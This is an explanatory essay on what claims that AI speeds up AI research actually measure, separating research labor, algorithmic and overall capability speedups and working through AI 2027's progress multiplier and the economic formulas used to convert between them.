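# What a multiplier on AI research progress multiplies: research labor, algorithmic progress or overall capability growth

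## What drives AI progress, and which parts of it can be sped up?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems more capable. Researchers think of changes to how a model learns, write the code to try them, run experiments, and add the successful ideas to the next large model. AI systems now do a growing part of this work, and forecasters and AI companies often express the effect as a multiplier, saying that AI makes research 2, 5 or 10 times faster. The multiplier can describe how much more researchers get done, how much faster algorithms improve, or how much faster AI capabilities grow overall. These three measures differ because research takes more than researchers' time, and model improvements come from more than research.

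### From research to a better model

A model's capability depends roughly on how much computing power ("compute") its developer uses to train it and how well the developer turns that compute into capability. Algorithmic progress means getting more capability from the same compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of the switch from LSTMs (an older type of neural network) to Transformers (the type behind today's language models). Better training data also counts as algorithmic progress. Epoch AI suspects that data accounts for most of the gains, which would make the word "algorithmic" slightly misleading. Many sources say "software progress" instead.

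Algorithmic progress has its own inputs, most obviously research labor. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) splits this labor into choosing ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code), running them and analyzing the results. The *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), a forecasting model, separates coding, where improvements get experiments done sooner, from research taste, the skill of picking experiments and learning from them. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable.

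Research also needs compute for experiments. Researchers can't reliably predict whether a change to a training method will help, so they train models with and without it and compare the results, which can be expensive. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected limited compute for experiments to hold back progress even if cognitive labor became abundant. They also thought AI labor could ease this constraint by getting significantly more insight from the available compute, for instance through better experimental design or smaller experiments.

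Put together, the chain looks like this:

- research labor + experiment compute → algorithmic progress
- algorithmic progress + training compute → more capable models

Experiment compute and training compute can come from the same data centers. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) imagine a typical month at an AI company in which most of the compute goes to one big training run and research teams divide the rest for small tests. The small tests improve the method that the big run applies.

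AI help enters this chain mainly as research labor. A model that writes code or watches over a training run adds to labor at once, but it does not add chips. Training compute grows when companies spend more and when manufacturers make better hardware, and better software affects both slowly. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on software because a developer can apply a better algorithm almost immediately, while a better chip design takes a long time to reach production at scale. A more capable model can also do more of the next round of research, which creates a feedback loop, but at any given time AI help speeds up overall capability growth less than it speeds up research labor.

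OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organization was running 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every human workday, and that experiments per active experimenter had reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Some of the rise in experiments per experimenter may be due to compute, which had also grown significantly. OpenAI expected the overall pace of progress to lag behind these figures, because the tasks hardest to automate become bottlenecks and compute is also a constraint.

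### Effective compute

Researchers need a common unit to add up gains from better algorithms and bigger training runs. They usually use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

Suppose a developer trains a new model with twice the compute of its last one, using improved methods that need only half as much compute to reach any given level of performance. Matching the new model with the old methods would have taken four times the last model's compute. Effective compute has therefore grown fourfold, although the developer's spending on compute (at constant prices) has only doubled.

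The example comes from METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI capabilities. METR also gives a more careful definition of the growth in effective compute between an earlier model and a later, better one. It is the factor by which a team would have had to scale up compute to match the later model using the algorithms available when the earlier model was built. The definition allows the team about three months to adapt those algorithms to the larger scale.

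This is a useful simplification, but "matching" a model presupposes some measure of performance, and no single benchmark works for models of drastically different ability. METR instead imagines a panel of experts judging the models' relative economic value. The efficiency gain from a new method can also depend on the scale of training. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at a training budget of 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. When gains grow with scale like this, a developer who only trains larger models will also seem to be making algorithmic progress, which makes the two sources of growth harder to separate.

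### Why progress comes in factors of ten

Effective compute grows by multiplication, so forecasters measure it on a logarithmic scale, usually in factors of ten (orders of magnitude). Going from 1 unit to 10 counts as the same amount of progress as going from 10 to 100, on the working assumption that each tenfold increase produces a roughly similar gain in capability. The log scale also lets forecasters add gains from different sources. A tenfold increase in training compute adds one order of magnitude and a hundredfold increase in efficiency adds two, for a total of three.

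"A year of progress" then means the factor by which effective compute grows in a year at some reference pace. If that factor is 10, a year at twice the pace multiplies effective compute by 100, not 20, and a year at three times the pace multiplies it by 1,000.

METR's survey of forecasters used this kind of measure. It defined a threefold acceleration as effective compute growing, in some two-year period before 2029, by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The eight AI forecasting experts in the survey gave this a median probability of 20%, and the ten "superforecasters", people with strong records at general forecasting, gave it 8%. Even with this definition, METR saw signs that some participants had understood the concepts differently, which suggests that these quantities are easy to confuse.

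Predicting how far progress will go requires a reference pace as well as a multiplier, and for algorithms the reference pace is very uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. If algorithmic progress ran 5 times faster for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 10^5, or 100,000, at the best guess. It would improve by 2^5, or 32, at the low end and by 50^5, or over 300 million, at the high end, so two people who agree on the multiplier could still expect outcomes seven orders of magnitude apart.

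### Three speedups and how to tell them apart

Each part of the chain has its own multiplier.

- The labor speedup, M_L, is how many times faster researchers would have to work, without AI help, to be as productive as they are with it. Test: would the company give up its AI tools in exchange for staff who work that many times faster?
- The algorithmic speedup, M_A, is how many times faster algorithmic progress runs with AI help than without it, at the same supply of computing power. Test: how many weeks without AI would it take to match the algorithmic gains of one week with AI, on the same computers?
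- The overall speedup, M_P, is how many times faster AI capabilities grow in total. Test: how many weeks without AI would it take to match one week's whole gain in effective compute, larger training runs included?

The test for M_L comes from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. At an M_L of 4, a company would be indifferent between its present situation and having no AI but having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, at the same quality and without burning out. Everything they do would speed up, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt points out in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that having four times as many employees would help much less.

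M_L is also not a count of what researchers produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, but calls that "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Engineers can write a lot of extra code that wasn't worth writing before.

Which speedup to quote depends on the purpose. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, Greenblatt prefers the labor speedup for describing how capable an AI system is, because it depends less on outside circumstances. The same system would produce a smaller M_A at a company short of experiment compute, and a smaller M_P in a period when most progress came from bigger training runs. M_P is more useful for predicting how soon much more powerful AI will arrive, because it includes all those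 circumstances. AI 2027, the scenario that Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast accompanies, uses a multiplier of the M_A kind.

"AI makes research 5 times faster" could be a claim about M_L, M_A or M_P. If it is about M_L, each researcher does a week's work in a day, but experiments of the same size still take as long to run, and it remains open how much sooner better algorithms arrive. If it is about M_A, a year's worth of algorithmic improvement arrives in about ten weeks, while training compute grows as it would have anyway. If it is about M_P, a year's worth of growth in AI capability from all sources arrives in about ten weeks. Life would be very strange in the M_P case, while the M_L case might look fairly normal from outside the company.

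This ambiguity can affect forecasts. When Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity uplift from its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, Greenblatt could not tell which kind of productivity the company meant. Greenblatt's own estimate of M_L at the time was about 1.55. An M_L of 4 would have shortened Greenblatt's median forecast for the full automation of coding from four years to about 1.3 years.

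### Faster than what?

All three speedups are ratios to a hypothetical world without AI help, so anyone who states a multiplier has to say which AI systems, if any, researchers in that world can use. Greenblatt's earlier definition allows any system that was public in January 2023. The 2026 version allows none, or only systems from 2020. Kokotajlo and Lifland rule out systems from after 2024. A coding assistant from mid-2024 is therefore allowed only in Kokotajlo and Lifland's baseline. Other things equal, a company would get a lower multiplier under their definition than under either of Greenblatt's on the same day.

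The baseline also needs a fixed workforce. Suppose a company's AI systems do most of the research and it lays off half its researchers. Its actual progress barely changes, but its estimated progress without AI becomes much slower because it has half the staff. The multiplier therefore jumps even though the AI is no better. Kokotajlo and Lifland avoid this by giving every company the same baseline, with the staff and compute that a fictional leading company would have had if earlier growth trends had continued. They call this the least bad solution they have found.

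Deciding which uses of AI count as help is harder. Developers now use AI models to generate training data and to grade other models' answers. A commenter on Greenblatt's earlier post objected that reasoning models might be impossible to build without this, however fast the staff worked, which would mean that fairly weak AI systems had already produced a large "labor speedup". Greenblatt replied that the term should cover only work that employees would otherwise or typically do, and conceded that this makes the definition less precise. Kokotajlo and Lifland draw a similar line. Their baseline researchers can use AI in a "static role", such as generating synthetic data, but not to improve the training process or run the research.

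M_P compares actual progress with progress in a world without AI help, rather than with past progress. Epoch AI has found that progress sped up on three measures of AI capability, with the speedup concentrated in programming and mathematics. This is evidence about overall progress, but it doesn't give a value for M_P, because a new training method or faster growth in compute could have caused the speedup without any help from AI.

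AI can also speed up research without visibly changing the rate of progress. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at public records of algorithmic optimization, including those for training a small language model (nanoGPT) and an image classifier (CIFAR-10). Both series include contributions from language models, but neither shows a clear change in slope, which METR finds somewhat puzzling given the recent excitement about AI-driven optimization. The lack of a clear change is evidence against a large M_A in these two areas, but it doesn't show that M_A is 1. If the remaining improvements are harder to find than the earlier ones, progress would have slowed without AI, and a steady trend could mean that AI has been making up the difference.

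## What did AI 2027 mean by its progress multiplier?

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain whose AI systems gradually take over its research. They automate coding in March 2027, and by that December OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The pace depends heavily on what *AI 2027* calls the "AI R&D progress multiplier". In an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled that the scenario has AI speeding up software progress 1.5 times in early 2026. The forecast behind the scenario puts the multiplier at 5 once coding is automated and at 2,000 for superintelligence.

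Kokotajlo and Lifland define the multiplier by comparing two hypothetical versions of the leading AI company, one that uses AI to speed up its algorithmic progress and one that doesn't. The comparison assumes that neither version significantly scales up its compute. A multiplier of N means that the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI help as it would in N weeks without it.

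This makes the number an algorithmic speedup, M_A, although "AI R&D progress" could easily be read to include the gains from bigger training runs.

### The conditions in the appendix

The limit on compute keeps bigger training runs out of the comparison. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest letting each version add about 1% to its computing power and at most 1% to the size of its largest training run, and only to try out better algorithms. If both versions could scale freely, both would gain from scaling, which would pull the ratio toward 1.

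Both versions have the same chips available for experiments, so the multiplier is lower if AI workers produce ideas faster than those chips can test them. Kokotajlo and Lifland leave out the tendency of improvements to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. They compare the two versions from the same starting point, with the same ideas left to discover, so a multiplier that stays at 5 doesn't imply that algorithms will keep improving at 5 times their old pace.

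The researchers who work without AI assistance can still use AI in "static" ways, such as generating synthetic data, running experiments on AI models and distilling them (training one model to imitate another).

AI 2027 uses OpenBrain's projected staff and compute as the baseline for every company. A startup with 50 researchers that built the same AI as OpenBrain would therefore get the same multiplier, regardless of how much the AI sped up the startup's own research. The multiplier thus describes an AI system more than a company. The baseline fixes compute as well as staff because AI workers can make better use of a large supply of compute than humans can. If compute weren't fixed, new chips would raise the multiplier even if the AI stayed the same.

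The 5 applies to a workforce projected from past trends, so multiplying the number of people at a real company in 2027 by 5 would not be meaningful. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that their choice makes the number less relevant to any particular situation, and say they are unsure what would be best. They also ask readers to ignore the complication that AI might lead a company to pursue different research from what humans would have chosen, even though the definition measures both research programs on a single scale of progress.

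### Four milestones

AI 2027 assigns a multiplier to each of four kinds of AI system. It also estimates how long human researchers would need to get from each to the next without AI help, with fixed staff and compute.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier | Median human-only time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work in AI research, as well as the best human coder but much faster and in many copies | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all |
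| Superhuman AI researcher | All of AI research, as well as the best human researcher but much faster and in many copies | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 | – |

"Much faster and in many copies" means that the company can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland projected that OpenBrain would have computing power equal to ten million H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) in 2027. They estimated that 5% of that could run 200,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher, which would do the work of 50,000 agents each working at 30 times the speed of the best humans.

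"Vastly better" means that the superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the company's best researcher as the best is above the median one, on a log scale. For example, if the best researcher's work is worth three times the median researcher's, the AI's work is worth nine times the best researcher's, before counting its speed and number of copies. Artificial superintelligence must meet a similar standard in every cognitive field, compared with the professionals in that field.

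The forecast divides human-only time by the multiplier to get calendar time. Lifland's example in the AXRP interview was three years of human work at 5 times the speed, which takes three-fifths of a year. The division is valid because both times cover the same research, with the same discoveries to make. In the simulation, the multiplier rises exponentially from its value at one milestone to its value at the next. If it rises this way from 5 to 25 as the research progresses, four years of human research take a little under five months. The simulation's median for that step was 0.3 years, which is somewhat shorter because of the 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

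### How coding 100 times faster becomes progress 5 times faster

Kokotajlo and Lifland split research into selecting experiments (having ideas, setting priorities, interpreting results) and implementing them (coding, running and monitoring). A superhuman coder implements the experiments, while human scientists direct teams of AI agents and still do most of the selecting.

Coding gets at least 30 times faster by definition. There are also far more AI coders than there were human ones, and each is as good as the best human, so AI 2027 guesses that the total speedup in coding is about 100 times. Most of this speedup doesn't carry over to research as a whole. Scientists still have to wait for experiments to finish, discuss the results and decide what to try next, and a superhuman coder doesn't make those steps much faster.

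If nothing else about the research changed, then, the gain would be modest. In a project where coding took half the time, making it instantaneous would only double the pace. The authors get to 5 by arguing that nearly free coding lets a company use its experiment compute much better. They list four ways this could happen, and one drawback:

- Flexible prioritization, 1.5 to 3 times. Suppose the most valuable team normally gets 20% of the compute. Giving it all of the compute today might make it only about 1.5 times faster, because the chips would sit idle, or do something unimportant, while people wrote code. With almost no wait for code, it could go about 5 times faster, so concentrating compute on the most urgent project becomes worthwhile.
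- Smaller experiments, 1.2 to 2 times. Saved compute now translates directly into faster research, so teams look for cheaper tests and put more effort into research that needs little compute, such as building complicated software around a model.
- Less waste, 1.2 to 2 times. The AI can check every experiment for bugs before it starts, watch it as it runs, and stop it once the answer is clear. Companies often leave even medium-sized experiments running overnight with nobody watching.
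- Fancier experiments, 1.1 to 1.5 times. With more code available, one experiment can test several variables or rule out more alternative explanations.
- Lack of diversity, 0.8 to 1 times. The AI coders are copies of one another and share blind spots, which may slow things down.

Multiplying the middle of each range (on a log scale) gives 2.12 × 1.55 × 1.55 × 1.28 × 0.89, or about 5.8, which matches the authors' result. Their 90% interval runs from 3.4 to 10. The product would be 1.9 with every factor at the low end of its range and 18 with every factor at the high end. The interval is narrower because the calculation treats the factors as independent, so a low value for one tends to offset a high value for another. I'm not sure they are independent.

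The gains may well move together, because the first three would all shrink if experiments needed more compute than Kokotajlo and Lifland expect. They say their real uncertainty is wider than the interval.

This multiplication doesn't use the 100-fold figure. Once coding takes negligible time, the estimate is essentially the same whether coding has become 50 or 1,000 times faster. This means there is no fixed 20-to-1 ratio between coding speed and algorithmic progress to apply to a company reporting, say, 10-fold faster coding. Lifland described a similar ceiling in the AI Futures Project's later model, where, as he recalled it, even unlimited coding labor speeds up software research by only about 15 times, because experiment compute and research taste stay fixed.

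Some critics argue from Amdahl's law, the rule that the steps you can't speed up limit the speed of the whole. They say that if AI can't help with a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research can never go more than 10 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that this holds only if researchers keep doing the same steps in the same proportions. An AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the pace of progress even if implementing them took half of researchers' time and got no faster. That is a good reply in principle, but it doesn't show how large the gains from reorganizing research would be. The five ranges are guesses at the size of those gains.

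### How much of it is guesswork

AI 2027 rounds 5.8 down to 5 after weighing reasons for a higher or lower number. The multiplier could be higher because a superhuman coder would also help somewhat with selecting experiments and could build richer training environments. However, time spent thinking and planning might become a bottleneck sooner than expected, which would lower it. AI 2027 calls the result "just a guess" and says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

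Another result from the same method gives a more specific reason to suspect that 5.8 is too high. When Kokotajlo and Lifland extended the method to the superhuman AI researcher, adding factors such as better research taste, they got a multiplier of 417, with a 90% interval from 130 to 1,900. They thought this "feels too high" and adopted 25 instead, because two other estimates came out at 26 and 24. The first was based on a thought experiment about researchers working 30 times faster, and the second on a survey.

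In the survey, five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated the multiplier for a similar scenario, both directly and factor by factor. Their direct answers averaged about 5, while the product of their separate factors was about 14. People may count overlapping gains twice when they estimate factors separately, or they may underestimate the total when asked for it directly. If the first explanation is right and the same discount applies to the superhuman coder, 5.8 would fall to about 2. This is only a rough check because there were so few respondents, but the authors do list the implausible 417 as a reason to go lower than their calculation.

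The higher multipliers build on the lower ones. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the authors asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there rather than the median. The median answer was 6.25 times, or 3.25 times for research taste alone. A superintelligent AI researcher is two of these median-to-best jumps above the best human, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so the multiplier goes from 25 to 250. The result is quite sensitive to the research-taste answer because the calculation squares it. An answer of 2 would have given 100, and 5 would have given 625.

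AI 2027 estimated that reaching artificial superintelligence would take a further improvement in research ability about 1.25 times as large as that last step. Taken literally, this would multiply progress by another 10^1.25, or about 18. AI 2027 reduced this factor to 8 to allow for diminishing returns, and 250 × 8 gives the 2,000 in the table.

The simulation treats the multipliers as fixed numbers, so none of this uncertainty enters it. The wide ranges around the forecast's dates come from uncertainty about human-only time. If a step again needs four years of human research and the first multiplier climbs to 25, the step takes about six months starting from 3.4, the bottom of the authors' interval, and about three months starting from 10, the top. An error within that interval would therefore change this step by a few months. A larger error, or one that carried over into the later multipliers,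 would have a bigger effect.

*AI 2027* warns that "much of this is guesswork", and a note added in December 2025 says the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

### When humans would never get there

In the scenario, the multiplier rises beyond 2,000 and reaches 1,000,000 by 2035. A multiplier of 100 is still a coherent comparison, meaning that AI does in a year what would take humans a century. At the higher levels the definition starts to stop working, because Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI eventually to make discoveries that human civilization could never have made, just as humans have made discoveries that chimpanzees never could. Researchers without AI would never catch up to such a discovery, however many weeks they had, so N is infinite.

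The authors say they aren't sure how to handle this. AI 2027 suggests reading 1,000,000 as a loose average over fields, with a multiplier of 1,000 in some, much more in others, and infinity in the rest. It can't be an ordinary average, since a single infinite value would make the average infinite, and AI 2027 puts "averages out" in quotation marks. The authors also say they put little effort into estimating where the multiplier would level off, because the story would go basically the same way if it stopped at 1,000.

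The multiplier becomes hard to interpret well before 2035 in the story. The 80% interval for the human-only time from the superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence runs from 2.4 years to 1,000,000 years. The authors think the upper end is probably too high, and it is unclear what a million years of research by a fixed group of people on the same computers would mean. A multiplier of 5 is much easier to interpret than the larger values, because a company could at least imagine doing the human-only research it uses for comparison.

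### From "progress multiplier" to "uplift"

The AI Futures Project renamed the progress multiplier "AI software R&D uplift", or "AI R&D uplift" for short, when it released its new model in December 2025. In the AXRP interview, Lifland explained the term as how much faster software research is going because of AI, "instantaneously". The full name is an improvement because the word "software" makes it clear that growth in compute doesn't count, but the short form leaves that word out.

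"Uplift" also brings a new ambiguity, since people commonly use it for worker productivity. Earlier in the same interview, the host, Daniel Filan, asked whether uplift was just how much more productive humans are with access to AI, and Lifland agreed. This was reasonable because they were talking about coders, but it describes a speedup in labor, while the quantity Lifland later defined is a speedup in algorithmic progress.

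The AI Futures Project now uses both kinds. In its summer 2026 update, it made "coding uplift" its preferred basis for predicting the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Coding uplift is how much AI speeds up those engineers. It is even narrower than M_L, which covers all research labor. Kokotajlo's median estimate of coding uplift was 2 at the time of the update and 20 for when the Automated Coder arrives.

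That 20 measures something different from AI 2027's 5, and at a different milestone, so the gap between them doesn't show that the authors became four times as optimistic about what automated coding would do. The Automated Coder only has to replace the company's human coders, while the superhuman coder had to match 30 copies of each of them working at 30 times the speed. The new model also drops the 30-fold speed and 30-fold numbers from its definition of a superhuman AI researcher, so its multiplier for that milestone isn't directly comparable with the old 25.

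According to the summer update, the front page of the model's website now plots the Epoch Capabilities Index by default, in place of effective compute. This index, from Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The model assumes that the score rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, and at the time of the update its estimate of the leading score was 161, growing by 15 points a year. Training compute and algorithmic progress both raise the score, so the slope of the curve shows the pace of overall capability growth. Doubling the slope to 30 points a year would therefore not be a multiplier of 2 in AI 2027's sense.

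The group still uses the name "AI software R&D uplift" when it grades AI 2027 against events. It estimates that events have moved at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace overall, but much more slowly on uplift. Part of the reason is that the group has since lowered its estimate of uplift at the scenario's start. It also now estimates uplift separately for a company's released models and the ones it uses internally. Previously, it graded both of the scenario's predictions against a single number.

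## How much faster do algorithms improve when researchers speed up?

Converting a labor speedup, M_L, into an algorithmic speedup, M_A, requires an assumption about how research labor and experiment compute combine. It also requires an estimate of M_L, and many of the productivity figures people quote for AI measure something else.

### Four meanings of "uplift"

In the Redwood Research post on Anthropic's fourfold figure, Greenblatt separates four quantities that "productivity uplift" could refer to:

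- Serial labor acceleration: Greenblatt's name for M_L.
- Parallel labor acceleration: how many times more staff the company would need, without AI, if the new people had the same mix of skills and knowledge as the current ones.
- Current work acceleration: how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
- Fraction of work done by AI: for example, the share of lines of code that AI wrote.

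Current work acceleration is usually higher than M_L because people use AI for things they would never have bothered to do by hand. Kwa (2026) gives examples from colleagues at METR, such as building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, or redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. If such a job takes an hour with AI and would have taken 20 hours without it, the speedup on that job is 20, even though the job may have been worth only an hour of anyone's time.

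The fraction of work done by AI is even harder to convert into a productivity multiplier. If AI does 90% of the work, staff may still be less than 10 times as productive, because the remaining 10% may take up most of their day and they also spend time gathering the context they need to instruct the AI.

Parallel labor acceleration is closer to M_L, but ten times as many staff are worth much less than staff who are ten times faster. Ten people often can't divide up one person's job, because each step depends on the result of the last, and they also have to keep each other informed. The AI Futures Model allows for this by raising the amount of parallel coding labor to a power of about 0.5, so it treats having ten times as many coders as equivalent to having the same coders work about 3.2 times faster. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*,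 use a power of 0.7 for a company growing from 800 to 4,000 technical staff, and 0.3 for one growing from 4,000 to 200,000. At those powers, a tenfold increase in staff is equivalent to staff working about 5 times faster in the first range and about 2 times faster in the second.

### A simple conversion

Suppose researchers worked X times faster and their experiment compute also grew X times. Greenblatt assumes that algorithmic progress would then go X times faster. If only the researchers speed up, the gain has to be smaller, and Greenblatt's guess at the formula is

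pace of algorithmic progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. The exponents add up to 1, which is what makes the pace rise X times when both inputs do. M_A compares progress with and without AI on the same computers, so the compute term cancels and leaves

M_A = M_L^a, with a = 0.55

An M_L of 4 then gives an M_A of about 2.15. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponent and finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put M_A between 1.5 and 2.6. The exponent matters more when calculating the M_L needed to reach a given M_A. To double the pace of algorithmic progress, a company would need an M_L of 3.5 at Greenblatt's best guess, 2.7 if the exponent is 0.7, and 10 if it is 0.3.

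Kwa uses the same exponent to calculate M_A from Anthropic's 8-fold rise in code per engineer. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI doesn't help with the other half, a Cobb-Douglas function for the researcher's own work gives an M_L of 8^0.5, or 2.83. Applying Greenblatt's exponent then gives an M_A of 1.77, so the pace of algorithmic progress less than doubles, even if every line of code is as valuable as before.

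Lines of code written with AI probably aren't all as valuable as those written without it. Kwa considers that AI may write 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, based on a noisy estimate from an earlier METR experiment. If AI also helps less with high-stakes code, Kwa calculates that M_L falls to between 1.84 and 2.08, and M_A to between 1.4 and 1.5. Kwa's central estimate of M_L is about 2.5, well above the 1.55 that Greenblatt had guessed a few months earlier, but the corresponding values of M_A are closer together, at about 1.66 and 1.27. Kwa presents all of this as a personal opinion that others at METR dispute.

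In this formula, M_A leaves out the growth in research effort that comes from added compute. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year, which would multiply research effort by 3^0.45, or 1.6, each year without any help from AI. If compute grew 8-fold over two years while M_L reached 3.5, research effort would be 5.1 times its starting level, but M_A would be only 2.

Company budgets give some evidence about the exponent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a company buys its research inputs at the lowest cost, each input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more of that input. In a Cobb-Douglas function, this percentage is the input's exponent. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. *The software intelligence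 explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) similarly uses an exponent of about two-thirds for compute. With a labor exponent of one-third, an M_L of 4 would give an M_A of only 1.6.

However, salaries buy more researchers, not faster ones. If parallel labor counts only to the power of 0.5, as in the AI Futures Model, the exponent on researcher speed would be about 0.5 for a company that spends a third of its research budget on staff. The budget evidence is therefore compatible with Greenblatt's guess, as long as companies spend efficiently.

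### When compute sets a ceiling

With a Cobb-Douglas function there is no limit to how fast algorithms can improve on today's chips, provided researchers are fast enough. The constant-elasticity form, usually called CES, allows for a limit. It has an extra parameter, ρ (rho), that sets how easily labor can stand in for compute. With equal weights on the two inputs and compute held fixed, the conversion is

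M_A = (½ × M_L^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ)

A negative ρ means that labor and compute are complements, so more of one is worth less and less without more of the other. If ρ is −0.4 and M_L is 10, the labor term is 10^−0.4, or about 0.40. The average of 0.40 and 1 is 0.70, so M_A is 0.70^−2.5, or about 2.4. As researchers get faster, the labor term shrinks toward zero, and M_A approaches a ceiling of 0.5^−2.5, or about 5.7. As ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches Cobb-Douglas with an exponent of 0.5.

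The table compares Cobb-Douglas with two values of ρ. The AI Futures Model uses −0.155 as its median, and −0.4 comes from a study of US manufacturing.

| M_L | M_A, Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) | M_A, ρ = −0.155 | M_A, ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Infinite | No limit | 87.5 | 5.7 |

For small speedups, it hardly matters which column is right. At an M_L of 2, the three answers are within 3% of one another, much less than the uncertainty about M_L itself. At 100, the highest is more than twice the lowest, and the gap keeps growing at higher values. Going from 100 to 200 raises M_A by 41% under Cobb-Douglas and by about 9% at ρ = −0.4. A company therefore can't learn much about the ceiling from the speedups it has today, and a sensible answer from Cobb-Douglas at an M_L of 3 is no particular reason to trust it at 300.

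The ceiling also depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights. At ρ = −0.4, lowering the weight on labor from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.4, and raising it to 0.7 increases the ceiling to 20. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which is 1 for Cobb-Douglas, 0.87 at ρ = −0.155 and 0.71 at ρ = −0.4. A fairly small difference in the measured elasticity can therefore change the result from a ceiling of about 6 to no ceiling.

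### Researchers who work 30 times faster

Kokotajlo and Lifland made this kind of conversion for AI 2027 without choosing a formula. They imagined replacing everyone at the fictional OpenBrain with a digital copy that works 30 times as fast. The chips would run no faster, so each hour of the copies' own time would come with only 1/30 of the usual compute. OpenBrain would therefore progress 30 times as fast as an ordinary company with 1/30 of its compute.

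Kokotajlo and Lifland also had to estimate how much an ordinary company would slow down if it lost most of its compute. They used two informal polls. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median respondent expected 10 times the compute to speed up their research by 1.2 to 2 times. In a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that research would run at 60% of its current pace with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought research at leading companies needs more compute than the respondents' work did, so they lowered 60% to 40%. They then extrapolated from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth and got 22%. Progress would run at 22% of 30 times the normal pace, which they round to 7 times.

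This corresponds to a Cobb-Douglas exponent of about 0.55, the same as Greenblatt's guess. The agreement is weak evidence, because the result depends on the adjustment from 60% to 40%. Without that adjustment, the same extrapolation would give roughly 14 times.

The factor of 7 covers only faster researchers. AI 2027's superhuman AI researchers are also 30 times as numerous, which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought would multiply progress by another 3, less than half the factor they estimated for making researchers 30 times faster. The extra workers could put more thought into each experiment, stop experiments as soon as there was a better use for the chips, and pursue research that needs little compute, such as machine learning theory. They estimated that making every worker as good as the company's best would multiply progress by another 2.5, and that a lack of diversity among near-identical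 AI workers would perhaps halve the total. Multiplying these factors gives about 26, which supported AI 2027's multiplier of 25.

### Experiment throughput and research taste

Greenblatt's formula puts everything researchers do into one number. The AI Futures Model instead separates carrying out experiments from choosing them, and calculates research effort as

research effort = experiment throughput × research taste

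Experiment throughput is how much experimenting the company gets done. The model calculates it from coding labor and experiment compute, using a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function with a median ρ of −0.155. It builds coding labor from many separate tasks, some of which AI can do. The model discounts both extra coders and extra chips. It raises compute to the power of 0.65, so 10 times the chips count as about 4.5 times.

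The ceiling of about 15 that Lifland recalled for unlimited coding labor is far below the table's 87.5, which assumes equal weights on labor and compute. At the same ρ, a ceiling of 15 corresponds to a weight of about two-thirds on compute. The modelers are very unsure of this ceiling, with a 90% interval from 2 to 201.

Research taste multiplies the company's throughput, so limited compute doesn't cap it in the same way. If AI triples throughput and doubles the value of the average experiment, M_A is 6. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. AI systems replace the researchers whose taste is worse than theirs, and the company's taste is the average over everyone who remains. The gain is small while AI replaces only the weakest researchers, and it grows faster once AI is better than nearly all of them. The AI Futures Project expects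 further improvements in coding to matter less and less as experiment compute becomes scarce, and its fastest scenarios usually depend on taste.

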